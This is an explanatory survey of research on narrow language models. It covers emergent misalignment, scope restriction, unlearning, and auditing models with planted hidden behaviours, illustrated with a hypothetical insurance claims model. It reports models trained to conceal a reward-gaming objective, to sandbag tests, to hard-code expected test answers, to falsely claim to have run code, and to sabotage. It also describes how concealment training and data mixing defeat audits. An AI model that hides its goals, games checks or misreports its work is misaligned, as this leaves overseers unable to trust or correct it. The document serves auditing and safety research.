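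Some developers deliberately reduce refusals, for example so that a security assistant will discuss computer viruses. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) trained two 7-billion-parameter models to stop refusing requests in one area. Refusals also fell in unrelated areas such as bias. Adding a small amount of training data from the affected areas largely restored refusals.

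### Why it spreads

One explanation is that bad training data brings out a character the model had already learned in its general training. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activations into many features, and found one associated with toxic characters. Strengthening this feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed the misalignment in fine-tuned versions.

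Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute this account in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. Before fine-tuning a model, they averaged its activations over the training prompts and measured how far the activations for each of 822 test prompts were from that average. The fine-tuned model tended to give more harmful answers to prompts that were closer to the average. The correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. A model told to play an evil character showed no such pattern. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that activations before fine-tuning predict which questions will get misaligned answers.

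The format of the training data also affects misalignment. Li and colleagues found that presenting the same content as programming tasks rather than requests for advice lowered misalignment by 52.5% on average. The two explanations may both be partly right, since fine-tuning could activate a toxic character most strongly on prompts that resemble the training data.

Evaluators also need to know which kind of similarity matters. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) crossed three subjects (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarizing). They fine-tuned a model on harmful answers in one of the 12 combinations and tested it on all of them. Misalignment spread more readily to other subjects within the same task than to other tasks within the same subject. A small network they trained from scratch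 on artificial data showed the same pattern.

For the claims sorter, this suggests testing how it sorts items unrelated to insurance, such as job applications or medical complaints. An evaluator who only asks it other questions about insurance might miss the worst behavior.

### Remedies, and how they can hide the problem

Stopping fine-tuning earlier sometimes prevents misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during fine-tuning on insecure code. In five of the seven runs that ended in misalignment, an earlier copy had learned at least 90% of the task and was not yet misaligned. Stopping early never worked for medical advice, where misalignment appeared after the models had learned an average of only 39% of the task. Even when stopping early seems to work, the problem may remain, since one early-stopped model behaved much like the fully trained version under adversarial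 prompts.

Another remedy is to add ordinary, well-behaved examples. Wang and colleagues eliminated the measured misalignment caused by training on insecure code by then fine-tuning on 200 benign examples. Developers can also mix such examples in from the start. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports that only one of six models with 8 or 9 billion parameters became significantly misaligned after fine-tuning on equal parts bad advice and ordinary chat. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) recommends choosing safety examples to which an aligned model and a misaligned model assign different probabilities. In its tests, these examples reduced misalignment, and the model still learned its task.

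The speed of such repairs can be misleading. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, seemed to repair a model with only 40 examples, which then resisted further bad training. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When they made the lengths similar, they could misalign the repaired model again.

Dubiński and colleagues found a more serious problem. They tested repaired models on the usual questions, then added an instruction to write the answer as a piece of text in the programming language Python, which resembles the original training data. The results for GPT-4o were:

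| Fine-tuning data | Misaligned answers, usual questions | Misaligned answers, Python instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% ordinary chat | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% ordinary chat | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 chat examples | about 0.1% | 0.4% |

Mixing chat data into the training made the model look safe but left it misaligned in the right context. Training on chat afterwards worked much better, though not perfectly. The context that triggers misalignment can also be a topic. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to someone bored on a fishing trip, compared with none to someone bored on a road trip.

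Even one of Betley's controls, a GPT-4.1 model trained on insecure code that users had requested for teaching, gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the question came with a note about preparing class materials. GPT-4o barely showed the effect. Anyone testing a claims sorter should therefore place some unrelated requests inside claim forms, because a plain chat may lack whatever triggers the bad behavior.

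### Restricting what a model will answer

A developer can also make the model decline everything outside its task. This is scope restriction, and there are several ways to do it:

- A system prompt, a standing instruction placed before each request, can tell the model to answer only certain kinds of request.
- Refusal training fine-tunes the model on allowed requests with proper answers and on other requests with a refusal.
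- Preference training shows the model a good and a bad response to the same request and makes the good one more likely.
- A separate filter decides whether a request is allowed. It may read the text or, in the case of a probe, the model's activations.
- Circuit breakers change the model's activations on forbidden requests so that it can't produce a coherent answer.

Circuit breakers compare a model's activations before and after training. Let *u* be the original model's activations on a request and *v* the new model's. On an allowed request, training minimizes the squared distance ‖*u* − *v*‖², which keeps the new activations close to the original ones. On a forbidden request, it minimizes max(0, cos(*u*, *v*)). The cosine is 1 when *u* and *v* point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, so training turns the new activations away from the ones that led to an answer.

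Yunis and colleagues compared these methods on Mistral 7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. In one test, the allowed requests were language tasks such as summarizing and judging the sentiment of reviews. The forbidden requests used in training were mathematics and programming. They then added unfamiliar kinds of forbidden request, such as asking for a recipe. The table converts their results to error rates:

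| Method | Allowed requests refused | Familiar forbidden requests accepted | Unfamiliar forbidden requests accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 10% | 30% | 58% |
| Refusal training | 1% | 5% | 72% |
| Preference training | 1% | 0% | 46% |
| Probe | 19% | 0% | 9% |
| Circuit breakers | 10% | 0% | 21% |
| Refusal training, then circuit breakers | 7% | 0% | 46% |

Refusal training works very well on the kinds of request included in training, but the model accepts 72% of requests of a kind that was absent, more than with the system prompt alone. The probe rejects most unfamiliar requests, but also nearly a fifth of the allowed ones. Refusal training did much better when Yunis and colleagues used a wider variety of forbidden requests, so a developer who can collect many kinds should probably try it first. They also found that probes worked less well on smaller models, which is a drawback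 for anyone who wants a small narrow model.

The methods also differ in how well the model does the allowed tasks. On a scale from 0 to 1, refusal training raised the score from 0.25 to 0.46, because its examples included correct answers. Circuit breakers left it at 0.25.

Circuit breakers were harder to get around with adversarial prompts, possibly because they changed the activations along the whole prompt, while refusal and preference training changed only those near its end. But circuit breakers were difficult to tune, and small changes in training length could greatly change the results.

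### How an average hides over-refusal

Safety tests count every refusal as a success, so excessive refusal is easy to overlook. In *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible* (2024), Wang, Hu and colleagues give the example of a model that won't explain how to kill (stop) a Python process. They reduced such false refusals by removing a single direction from the model's activations, without making it less safe. Circuit breakers can also increase false refusals. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024), models with circuit breakers refused more of a set of 500 harmless requests from real users, though still far fewer than Anthropic's Claude 3 did.

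Suppose an insurer tests two versions of its claims model on 1,000 requests. The numbers are invented.

| Kind of request | Example | Right response | Requests | Errors, model A | Errors, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In scope | Put a water-damage claim in a category | Answer | 100 | 2 | 30 |
| Near scope | Advise a customer on disputing a decision | Decline | 100 | 40 | 12 |
| Out of scope | Write a poem | Decline | 800 | 8 | 8 |
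| **All** | | | 1,000 | 50 | 50 |

Both models are right 95% of the time on this test, but a model that refused everything would be right 90% of the time. Model B refuses 30% of the claims it is supposed to sort, while model A refuses only 2%. Giving the three kinds of request equal weight doesn't distinguish the models either, since both then have an average error rate of 14.3%.

In use, most requests would be real claims. If 950 of every 1,000 requests are in scope, 40 near scope and 10 out of scope, model A makes about 35 errors and model B about 290. Model A may still be the wrong choice if bad advice about a dispute could lead to a lawsuit. The insurer needs all three error rates and estimates of how often each kind of request arrives and what each error costs.

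Yunis and colleagues' second test shows the same thing with real models. This time the test allowed mathematics and programming and forbade the language tasks. Averaged over the three kinds of request, circuit breakers gave the right decision 93% of the time and preference training 92%. But the model with circuit breakers refused 16% of allowed requests, compared with 1% after preference training. The system prompt alone led to the same 16% refusal rate, and the model with circuit breakers still used that prompt, so a better prompt might have prevented many of these refusals.

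In a real test, the near-scope requests need the most care. They should include allowed requests that look forbidden, such as a claim that describes a stabbing in detail, and forbidden requests that look like claims.

### Removing an ability

A model that declines a request may still be able to fulfill it. Capability removal aims to remove that ability, and the main question is whether further training restores it.

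The most direct method is to keep the relevant text out of pre-training. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes models of 6.9 billion parameters trained on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering of the training data. The strictest filter used a list of blocked terms and removed 8.4% of documents from the main stage of training and 9.4% from the final stage. Such a list probably also removes many harmless documents. The version most resistant to retraining combined this filter with circuit breakers and another safeguard added after pre-training.

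Filtering has to happen before the most expensive part of training, so a company that starts from somebody else's model can't use it. It also works badly when the intended task needs the knowledge that filtering removes. A pharmacy assistant, for example, has to know which doses are poisonous. A filtered model can still use information it is given, so someone could supply some of the missing facts in a prompt or through a search tool.

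Unlearning instead trains a finished model to lose an ability. This takes less compute but is much less durable. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) found in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that a few steps of fine-tuning easily reverse current methods. Even in an idealized case, where they trained a model to imitate another that had never seen the unwanted information, further training could easily restore the ability. Two models can therefore give nearly the same answers even though one has kept most of what it needs for the forbidden task.

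Distillation can make the removal last longer. When Lee and colleagues trained a new network with random starting weights to imitate the unlearned model, it acquired the wanted abilities but not the unwanted ones. The new network never had the old weights, so it had nothing to recover. But training a network from random weights takes a great deal of training, as the pruning experiments also showed. Lee and colleagues therefore propose adding random noise to a copy of the unlearned model, then training the copy to imitate the version without noise. The noise damages whatever remains of the unwanted ability, but the copy keeps enough of its old weights to need less training than a network that starts from random ones. They report that this also made removal more robust on a benchmark of hazardous knowledge.

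Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues proposed in 2024, trains a model so that an unwanted ability can be removed later. The developer reserves part of the network and labels training examples that involve the ability. For these examples, the training algorithm blocks gradients, which determine how each weight is adjusted, everywhere except in the reserved part. Deleting that part after training should remove the ability without the entanglement that makes ordinary pruning unreliable. However, the rest of the network could still learn the ability from unlabeled examples, and the deletion may damage wanted skills that came to rely on the reserved part.

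Distillation can also pass misalignment from teacher to student. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, a version of GPT-4.1 that had become misaligned through training on insecure code wrote sequences of numbers. The researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but training on the rest could still make a student misaligned. Askin and colleagues found that misalignment passes to the student even when the student writes all the text itself and the teacher only scores it. Their students started from the same weights as the teacher before it was misaligned, whereas Lee and colleagues' new network started from random ones. This may be why distillation passed on an unwanted trait in the first case but not an unwanted ability in the second. In any case, a developer who distills a narrow model should test both the teacher and the student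 outside the task.

### What an evaluator can conclude

Suppose a narrow model fails or refuses every forbidden request in a test. What this shows depends on how the developer narrowed the model:

| Approach | What a good result supports | What could undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the task only | Little about other tasks | A differently worded request |
| System prompt, refusal or preference training | The model declines requests like those tested | Unfamiliar or disguised requests, retraining |
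| Separate filter | The whole system declines such requests | Removing or deceiving the filter |
| Circuit breakers | The model can't answer such requests coherently as it stands | Unfamiliar requests, retraining |
| Unlearning | The model doesn't show the ability at present | Brief retraining |
| Filtered pre-training, or distillation after unlearning | The model may lack the ability | Long retraining, or facts supplied from outside |

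Brief fine-tuning can test whether a narrow model lacks an ability, provided the result is compared with that of a similar model that never had it. If the narrow model learns the task in 50 training steps and the comparison model needs 5,000, most of the ability was probably still there. If both need about 5,000, the removal probably worked, at least against that method of retraining.

The evidence needed depends on who controls the weights. If an insurer runs the model on its own servers, customers can't retrain it, so evidence that the system reliably declines requests outside its task may be enough. Once the developer publishes the weights, anyone can remove a filter or fine-tune the model to stop refusing, so only evidence that the model can't do other tasks offers much assurance.

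## Audits of models with planted behaviours

When an audit of the insurer's claims model finds nothing, there may be nothing to find, or the auditors may have missed it.

Researchers measure how often auditors miss unwanted behaviour by planting it in a model. They train the model to behave that way, and usually to hide it. Auditors who don't know what the behaviour is then investigate the model and report what they think it is. Including some models with no planted behaviour shows how often the auditors raise false alarms.

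### A hidden objective

In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran a test of this kind on a version of Claude. Reward models rate a language model's responses during reinforcement learning, and the researchers gave this version the hidden objective of getting high scores from them even when people would prefer a different response. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, the researchers taught it that reward models have 52 flaws, all of them invented, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to conceal the objective.

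Four teams investigated the model. Three had its weights and a sample of its training data, and all three discovered the objective. The fourth could only send prompts and read the responses, and failed to discover it. Four teams are too few to estimate a success rate, and because the successful teams all had both the weights and the data, the outcome doesn't show which mattered more. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that when AI agents later attempted the same task, tools for reading the network's internals and tools for searching the training data were both key.

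Having this model write the user's next message instead of its own reply sometimes revealed its objective, because the concealment training had covered only the assistant's side of the conversation. The technique isn't reliable, though. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, planted the same objective in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, and after their concealment training the user messages revealed almost nothing. They found a feature inside the network that became active wherever the model exploited one of the flaws, but they didn't test whether auditors would have recognized what it meant.

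People can attempt such a test only once, because afterwards they know the answer. AI agents can start each attempt without that knowledge, so researchers can run them many times and compare tools. Anthropic's agent found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts, and in 42% when another agent combined the findings of many parallel runs. Anthropic used this test while developing the agent, so both figures may be somewhat high.

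### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

An auditor who has both the fine-tuned model and the original can compare their internals directly. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, do this without any of the training data:

1. Run both models on the same 10,000 passages of ordinary web text. Record the activations halfway through each network for the first five tokens of every passage.
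2. At each of the five positions, subtract the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's, and average the result over all the passages.
3. Insert this average difference into a short prompt and list the tokens to which the model then gives the highest probability.
4. Ask the fine-tuned model for something unrelated, and add the average difference to its activations at every token while it answers.

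In symbols, if *f* is the fine-tuned model's activation at a given position and *o* is the original's, the average difference is

δ = mean of (*f* − *o*)

and the last step replaces *f* with *f* + αδ. The factor α is as large as it can be without making the text incoherent, so this step exaggerates whatever fine-tuning did to the model. One of the test models had learned a preference for cats from training data that consisted only of number sequences. When Minder and colleagues asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist and added the difference, it offered a "cozy cat coffee".

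They tested the method on 33 fine-tuned models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. Most had learned false facts, such as bad rules for baking cakes, and others had learned to give harmful advice or to keep a word secret. GPT-5 acted as the auditor and described what each model appeared to have learned. Another model graded the description from 1 to 5, where 2 generally meant the broad subject was right and 4 or 5 required specific details. Here, a question means one prompt sent to both models.

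| Auditing agent | Questions allowed | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| With activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Without them | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The agent did far better with the differences and no questions than with 50 questions and no differences. This is encouraging for someone auditing the claims model, provided the insurer started from an open model the auditor can download. The auditor may not need the exact starting model, because the agent did about as well when Minder and colleagues compared some of the fine-tuned models with an earlier version that had never had chat training.

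However, a grade of 2 would help this auditor little, because the auditor already knows that the training data concerned insurance claims. The auditor wants to know whether the model also learned something else, such as a habit of rejecting claims from one neighborhood, but the agent found specific details much less often. Subtracting the original model also removes everything the two models share, so the method can't reveal bad behavior that the insurer's model inherited.

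The traces seem to come from overfitting. If every training example is about cake, the network can lower its loss by representing cake all the time, even at the start of a text about something else. To test this, Minder and colleagues replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activations that lies along δ with the original model's values. This made three models worse at predicting their fine-tuning data. It made two of them better at predicting ordinary text, as we would expect if the traces come from overfitting. The third had changed so much that almost any replacement disrupted it.

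Mixing ordinary text into the training data weakens the traces. Adding 4,000 ordinary web documents to 40,000 documents about a false fact reduced the traces substantially. With 40,000 ordinary documents added, no agent averaged a grade above 2. The added text also made the models learn the false facts less thoroughly, especially a 1-billion-parameter Llama.

Developers have good reasons to use such mixtures. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* found that mixing specialised text with general text reduces overfitting and makes a better specialist, so a well-trained narrow model may be harder to audit by comparing activations than a badly trained one. Dubiński and colleagues found that mixing ordinary chat with insecure code hid misalignment from the usual test questions. The same mixture might therefore defeat both activation comparisons and routine prompts, though nobody seems to have tried both methods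 on the same models.

### AuditBench

How much an auditing tool helps can depend on how the behaviour was planted, so researchers need to test tools on many kinds of model. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B. Some, such as flattering the user, appear in almost every conversation, while others, such as giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, need the right context.

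Each behavior was planted in two ways. Some models trained on 40,000 invented documents that described the behavior. Others trained on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Each model then went through one of two kinds of concealment training. The weaker kind used only examples of concealing the behavior, while the stronger kind also penalized examples of revealing it. With 14 behaviors, this gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

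Before concealment training, the document-trained models revealed their behaviour in response to about 51% of probing prompts, and the conversation-trained models in response to about 9%. Sheshadri and colleagues report in a summary of the work that the stronger concealment training cut these rates to about 2% and 1%.

The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Claude model, which could always chat with the model it was investigating. It usually had one further tool as well. At the end it could name up to ten behaviors, and the audit succeeded if any of them was right. Each combination of model and tool had 16 runs. Several of the tools use unusual kinds of prompt:

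- Prefilling writes the beginning of the model's answer and lets the model continue.
- User sampling has the model write the user's messages.
- Text completion gives the model raw text to continue, with no chat format.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Activations steered toward honesty | 22.3% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Any of the three kinds of prompt, written by the agent | 34.5–35.0% |
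| Prefilling, with many prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| User sampling, with many prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Text completion, with many prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |

The unusual prompts helped only when a helper model wrote a varied set of them and ran them all. On its own, the agent never tried text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. It also had trouble using good evidence. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test answers. A tool for reading the model's activations pointed to competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable auditor than Haiku 4.5 would probably get more out of the same tools.

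How the developers planted the behaviour affected success even more than the choice of tool did. Text completion succeeded on about 85% of the document-trained models and, by implication, on only about 31% of the conversation-trained ones. A model trained on documents about its own behaviour tends to reproduce them when it continues raw text, so text completion suits these models unusually well. Averaged over all the tools, success ranged from 51.3% on document-trained models with weak concealment to 22.2% on conversation-trained models with strong concealment.

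Tools that read or change activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% in the easiest group. Against strong concealment, they lowered it by almost 4 percentage points, apparently because they distracted the agent. This doesn't necessarily contradict the 2025 result, where only the teams with access to the weights succeeded, because those teams also had training data and the AuditBench agent did not. The best AuditBench tools also require control over the exact text that enters the model, which an ordinary chat service doesn't provide. An outside auditor who can only use the insurer's website should therefore expect a success rate closer to the 35.5% of plain chat, or lower.

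*Introspection Adapters* (2026) presents a small add-on that makes a model report what it has learned. The paper reports that the add-on outperformed every earlier tool on AuditBench and that 50 of the 56 models disclosed their planted behavior at least occasionally. *WaXup* (2026) found that such an add-on quickly memorizes the 520 models used to train it. Averaging the weights of several of those models to make new training cases improved its results on AuditBench. Because these add-ons learn from planted behaviors, they may be less useful for behaviors that were not planted.

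### Behavior that nobody planted

Success on planted behaviors probably overstates how well the same tools would work on behavior learned in ordinary training. Minder and colleagues also examined models with broad chat training and found few traces or none. Models adapted to a wider domain fell in between. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that their models may be easier to audit for this reason. Their results are consistent with this. Half of the conversation-trained models' examples were ordinary conversations, and these models were harder to audit than the document-trained ones. The two groups also differed in other ways, so the ordinary conversations may not be the cause.

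Planted-behavior tests are therefore fairly realistic for behavior introduced by the insurer's own fine-tuning, because the claims model is itself a narrow fine-tune. They are a worse guide to behavior inherited from the underlying general model, or to audits of a frontier model.

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, tested a method on both planted and unplanted behavior. The auditor writes a few hundred blatant examples of a suspected behavior and fine-tunes the model on them, but updates only a random fraction *p* of the trainable weights. If *e*(*p*) is how strongly the model shows the behavior afterwards, the auditor calculates

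*R*(*p*) = *e*(*p*) ÷ *e*(1)

and compares the result with that of a control. A model that already has the behavior in some contexts should need to change fewer weights to show it everywhere. With too few weights, no model learns the behavior, and with all of them every model does. The useful range was usually between 3% and 25%.

Kane and colleagues planted bad habits, such as leaving out safety warnings, in five 8-billion-parameter models. The habits appeared only when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review the responses. Ten prompting attacks revealed no difference between these models and five controls, but training 5% of the weights distinguished each model from its control. The method also distinguished seven 14-billion-parameter AuditBench models from the original model, even with examples that were only related to the planted behavior. However, Kane and colleagues had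 selected these seven because each showed its behavior clearly.

Later tests covered behavior that nobody had planted on purpose. Google's Gemma 3 27B tends to express apparent distress after several turns of conversation. Training 15% to 25% of the weights in an adapter brought this out about as strongly as training all of them, which was not true of two comparison models. A Qwen model with 35 billion parameters sometimes claims to have run code that it never ran. With 5% of the weights, *R* was 0.64 for this behavior and 0.00 for both lashing out in anger and recommending hard drugs. An earlier large search for prompts had triggered the false claims about code but neither of the other two behaviors.

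To use the method, an auditor doesn't need to know when a behavior appears, but does need to suspect the behavior, write examples of it, and have permission to train the model. Kane and colleagues haven't established how often the method gives a wrong answer. An auditor could try it on the claims model with examples of rejecting valid claims from one neighborhood. A second model, fine-tuned on claims known to be correctly labeled, would be a fairer control than the original general model, because the claims model may learn any new rule about claims faster just from having trained on claim forms.

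### False alarms

Every AuditBench model has a planted behavior and the agent gets ten guesses, so the success rate doesn't account for false alarms. Other tests have included harmless models. In Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues' *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), a person working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and didn't flag either of two harmless ones. The sabotaging models had not been trained to hide their behavior. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder audit of five models, some of which deliberately underperformed on tests. The auditors missed one of these and flagged all three harmless models, whose odd but innocent habits looked suspicious.

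A test on much narrower models shows how these errors can combine. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained eight small models to predict death or disability after a stroke from 25 facts about the patient. These aren't language models, and an auditor can vary each input in turn. Liu and Yang then made 24 copies and planted one flaw in each. Some flaws lowered the predicted risk for a group of patients by 1 on the log-odds scale, which turns a risk of 50% into 27%. Others reversed the effect of a known risk factor or added a sudden jump in risk at some age or blood pressure.

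OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audited every model three times and could only submit inputs and read predictions. It found the flaw in 69 of 72 audits of flawed models. All three misses were on the model with the smallest of the reversed effects. This success rate is far higher than the 35.5% for plain chat on AuditBench. The short list of inputs probably helped, but the auditor was also a much stronger model, the instructions named the three kinds of problem, and the flaws were large. A simple script written to find those three kinds found all 24 flaws.

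GPT-6 Astra also reported many other problems, including at least one in 21 of 24 audits of the clean models. Across all the audits, 60% of the reports that a program could check failed, though most of these described something real but too small to count.

Suppose that one model in ten has a serious flaw. If an alarm goes off for a share *s* of flawed models and a share *f* of clean ones, the chance that a model with an alarm is flawed is

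0.1*s* ÷ (0.1*s* + 0.9*f*)

If any reported problem counts as an alarm, *s* is close to 1 and *f* is 21 ÷ 24, or 0.875. The chance is then about 11%, barely higher than before the audit. A stricter rule could count only the first problem on the list, and only if it passes the automatic check. GPT-6 Astra nearly always listed the planted flaw first, so *s* would be about 0.94, while *f* would fall to 6 ÷ 24, or 0.25. The chance would rise to about 30%. This calculation treats all six of those alarms as false, though some may have identified real faults that the clean models learned from the data. For a narrow model with a few defined inputs, a program could easily check every reported problem before a person reads the list.

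### A narrow model as the auditor

The auditor can also be a narrow model, much like Rahman and colleagues' Scout, which checked a larger agent's work. One experiment used a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to look for emergent misalignment.

The audit covered two copies of Gemma 3 12B, one fine-tuned on 5,000 examples of insecure code and the other on 5,000 examples of secure code. The small judge learned from about 1,800 other examples in the same collection to score insecure code at 100 and secure code at 0. It then scored both copies' answers to everyday safety questions, such as whether deli meat is safe to eat during pregnancy.

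The judge had trained only on code, but it gave significantly higher scores to the answers from the copy trained on insecure code, though the difference was small by the usual statistical standard. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much larger model working from a prompt, couldn't tell the two copies apart on these questions, and neither could the small Gemma model before its training. The misaligned answers rarely gave openly dangerous advice and differed mainly in how they described risks.

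On programming requests, the small judges ranked the two copies correctly in about 66% of pairs, and Sonnet did so in about 64%. Establishing a difference that small would take several thousand pairs. The comparison also favored the small judges, because the audited models' code resembled the examples those judges were trained on.

Early versions of the judge had learned to recognize fine-tuning of any kind, so they flagged a model fine-tuned on harmless data as well as misaligned ones. This would make them useless for auditing a claims model that is already known to be fine-tuned. Adding good and bad medical advice to the judge's training data made it worse on the everyday questions, probably because the two kinds of advice also differed in style.

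The finished judge also missed a serious security hole. One of the audited models wrote code that would run whatever text a user typed in. Sonnet flagged it, but the small judges rated the code as secure because none of their training examples contained that kind of mistake.

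## Inspecting small networks and bounding their error rates

People who propose narrow models often want them to be small as well. A small network helps an auditor because it has fewer parts to inspect, while a narrow task helps because it has fewer kinds of input to test and may allow only a few outputs.

A system can have one advantage without the other. A 3-billion-parameter chatbot is small but accepts any text. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ different 100-token prompts, so testers can try only a tiny fraction of them. Conversely, the insurer could use a frontier model to sort claims and have ordinary software discard any output that isn't one of twelve category codes. That system could still misfile a claim, but it couldn't send a phishing email, however capable the model is.

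### What a clean test record shows

Suppose an auditor draws past claims at random and checks whether the model gives each one the right code. If the model's true failure rate is *p* and the tests are independent, the chance of *n* tests without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996.

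| Tests without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a million requests |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |
| 3 billion | 0.0000001% | 0.001 |

The last row, one failure in a billion runs, is the target in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026). Few people could afford to run that many tests on a language model.

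The bound of 3 ÷ *n* after *n* tests without a failure doesn't depend on the model's size, so 3,000 such tests support the same 0.1% bound for a small model as for a frontier model. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7 ÷ *n*. A developer who fixes that failure needs a fresh sample of 3,000 tests to claim the 0.1% bound, because the fix may work only on the original tests.

*Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) applies the formula to a real task. Four language models translated written requirements into SysML v2, a language for describing engineered systems, and revised each translation until it followed the language's rules. All 604 cases succeeded, which gives an upper bound of about 0.5% on the error rate. But 604 is four times 151, so it seems the same 151 prompts went to all four models. If the models tend to fail on the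 same prompts, the tests aren't independent and the bound could be as high as 2%. A valid translation that described the wrong system would also presumably count as a success.

A model's failure rate therefore depends on how failure is defined and how the model is used. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) includes both in its definition of reliability. Narrow tasks help most here, because an insurer can define a misfiled claim and sample last year's claims, but nobody can draw a representative sample of everything people might ask a chatbot.

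### When inputs change or someone looks for failures

The bound covers inputs drawn the same way as the tests. It could fail badly on other inputs if errors cluster, and Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, found that they do. They turned grade-school word problems into templates with blanks for names and numbers, which gave about 100,000 versions of each problem. Each model answered a problem many times, and they scored its majority answer.

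In one template, 82% of the failures of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b occurred when a particular fraction was 2/7. In another, 81% of the failures of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite occurred when an area was 35, because the model got 35 × 43 wrong. Sampling more answers and taking the majority removed random errors but not these systematic ones.

The bound can fail when the mix of claims changes. Suppose, in an invented example, that the claims model fails on 0.05% of claims, and 80% of its failures involve flooded basements, which make up 1% of claims. It then fails on 4% of flooded-basement claims and about 0.01% of the rest. It has a 22% chance of passing all 3,000 random tests, which would give a bound of 0.1%. If a storm then raises flooded basements to 30% of claims, the overall failure rate rises to 1.2%, twelve times that bound.

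Someone who searches for failures can do much more damage. A fraudster needs to find only one false claim that the model accepts. If the model always gives the same answer to the same form, the fraudster can reuse the wording, and the failure rate on those claims is 100%.

Auditors can also search for failures. Kim and colleagues start with random inputs, then sample more often from the values that appear in failures. To recover the ordinary failure rate, they weight each failure by its input's probability under random sampling divided by its probability under the new sampling. In the best case, this needed 156 times fewer model runs than random testing for equally precise estimates. On one template, they estimated failure rates of 0.025% for gpt-oss-20b and 0.061% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math. Either model could plausibly pass 3,000 random tests without a failure. The method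 needs a task with few variables and answers that a program can check, so it suits forms with fixed fields better than free text.

Repeated attempts matter most for dangerous tasks with several steps. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calculates how the risk depends on how much progress a failed attempt erases. Suppose a task has four steps, each attempt at a step succeeds 1% of the time, and an agent makes 100 such attempts in total. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, it needs four successes in a row, and its chance of finishing is about one in a million. The chance rises to 1.8% if the agent keeps its progress, because any four successes are then enough.

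The same test results can therefore support very different claims. If an agent fails all ten tests of each of four steps, and failures in use erase all its progress, an auditor can say with 97.5% confidence that it has at most a 1% chance of finishing within 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress, the auditor can say this for only 10 attempts. Both figures assume that the agent is never more likely to succeed in use than it was in the tests, whatever has happened before, and the tests can't check this assumption.

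### Training a network that people can read

Looking inside a network could reveal a failure that random tests miss, and a small network has less to inspect. But small networks aren't necessarily easy to understand, since several skills can share the same neurons. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) examined Pythia-70m, a small general model with 70 million parameters. They switched off one weight at a time and had another language model write a rule for where in a text that weight mattered. Only 0.4% of the weights they sampled had a rule that was reliable on new text.

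Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, tried to make networks easier to read by training them with very few connections. A neuron with only a few connections can't easily spread one concept over many other neurons. The researchers trained their models on Python code, and after every training step the algorithm set all but the largest weights in each weight matrix to zero. The share it kept shrank over the first half of training, until about 1 weight in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models.

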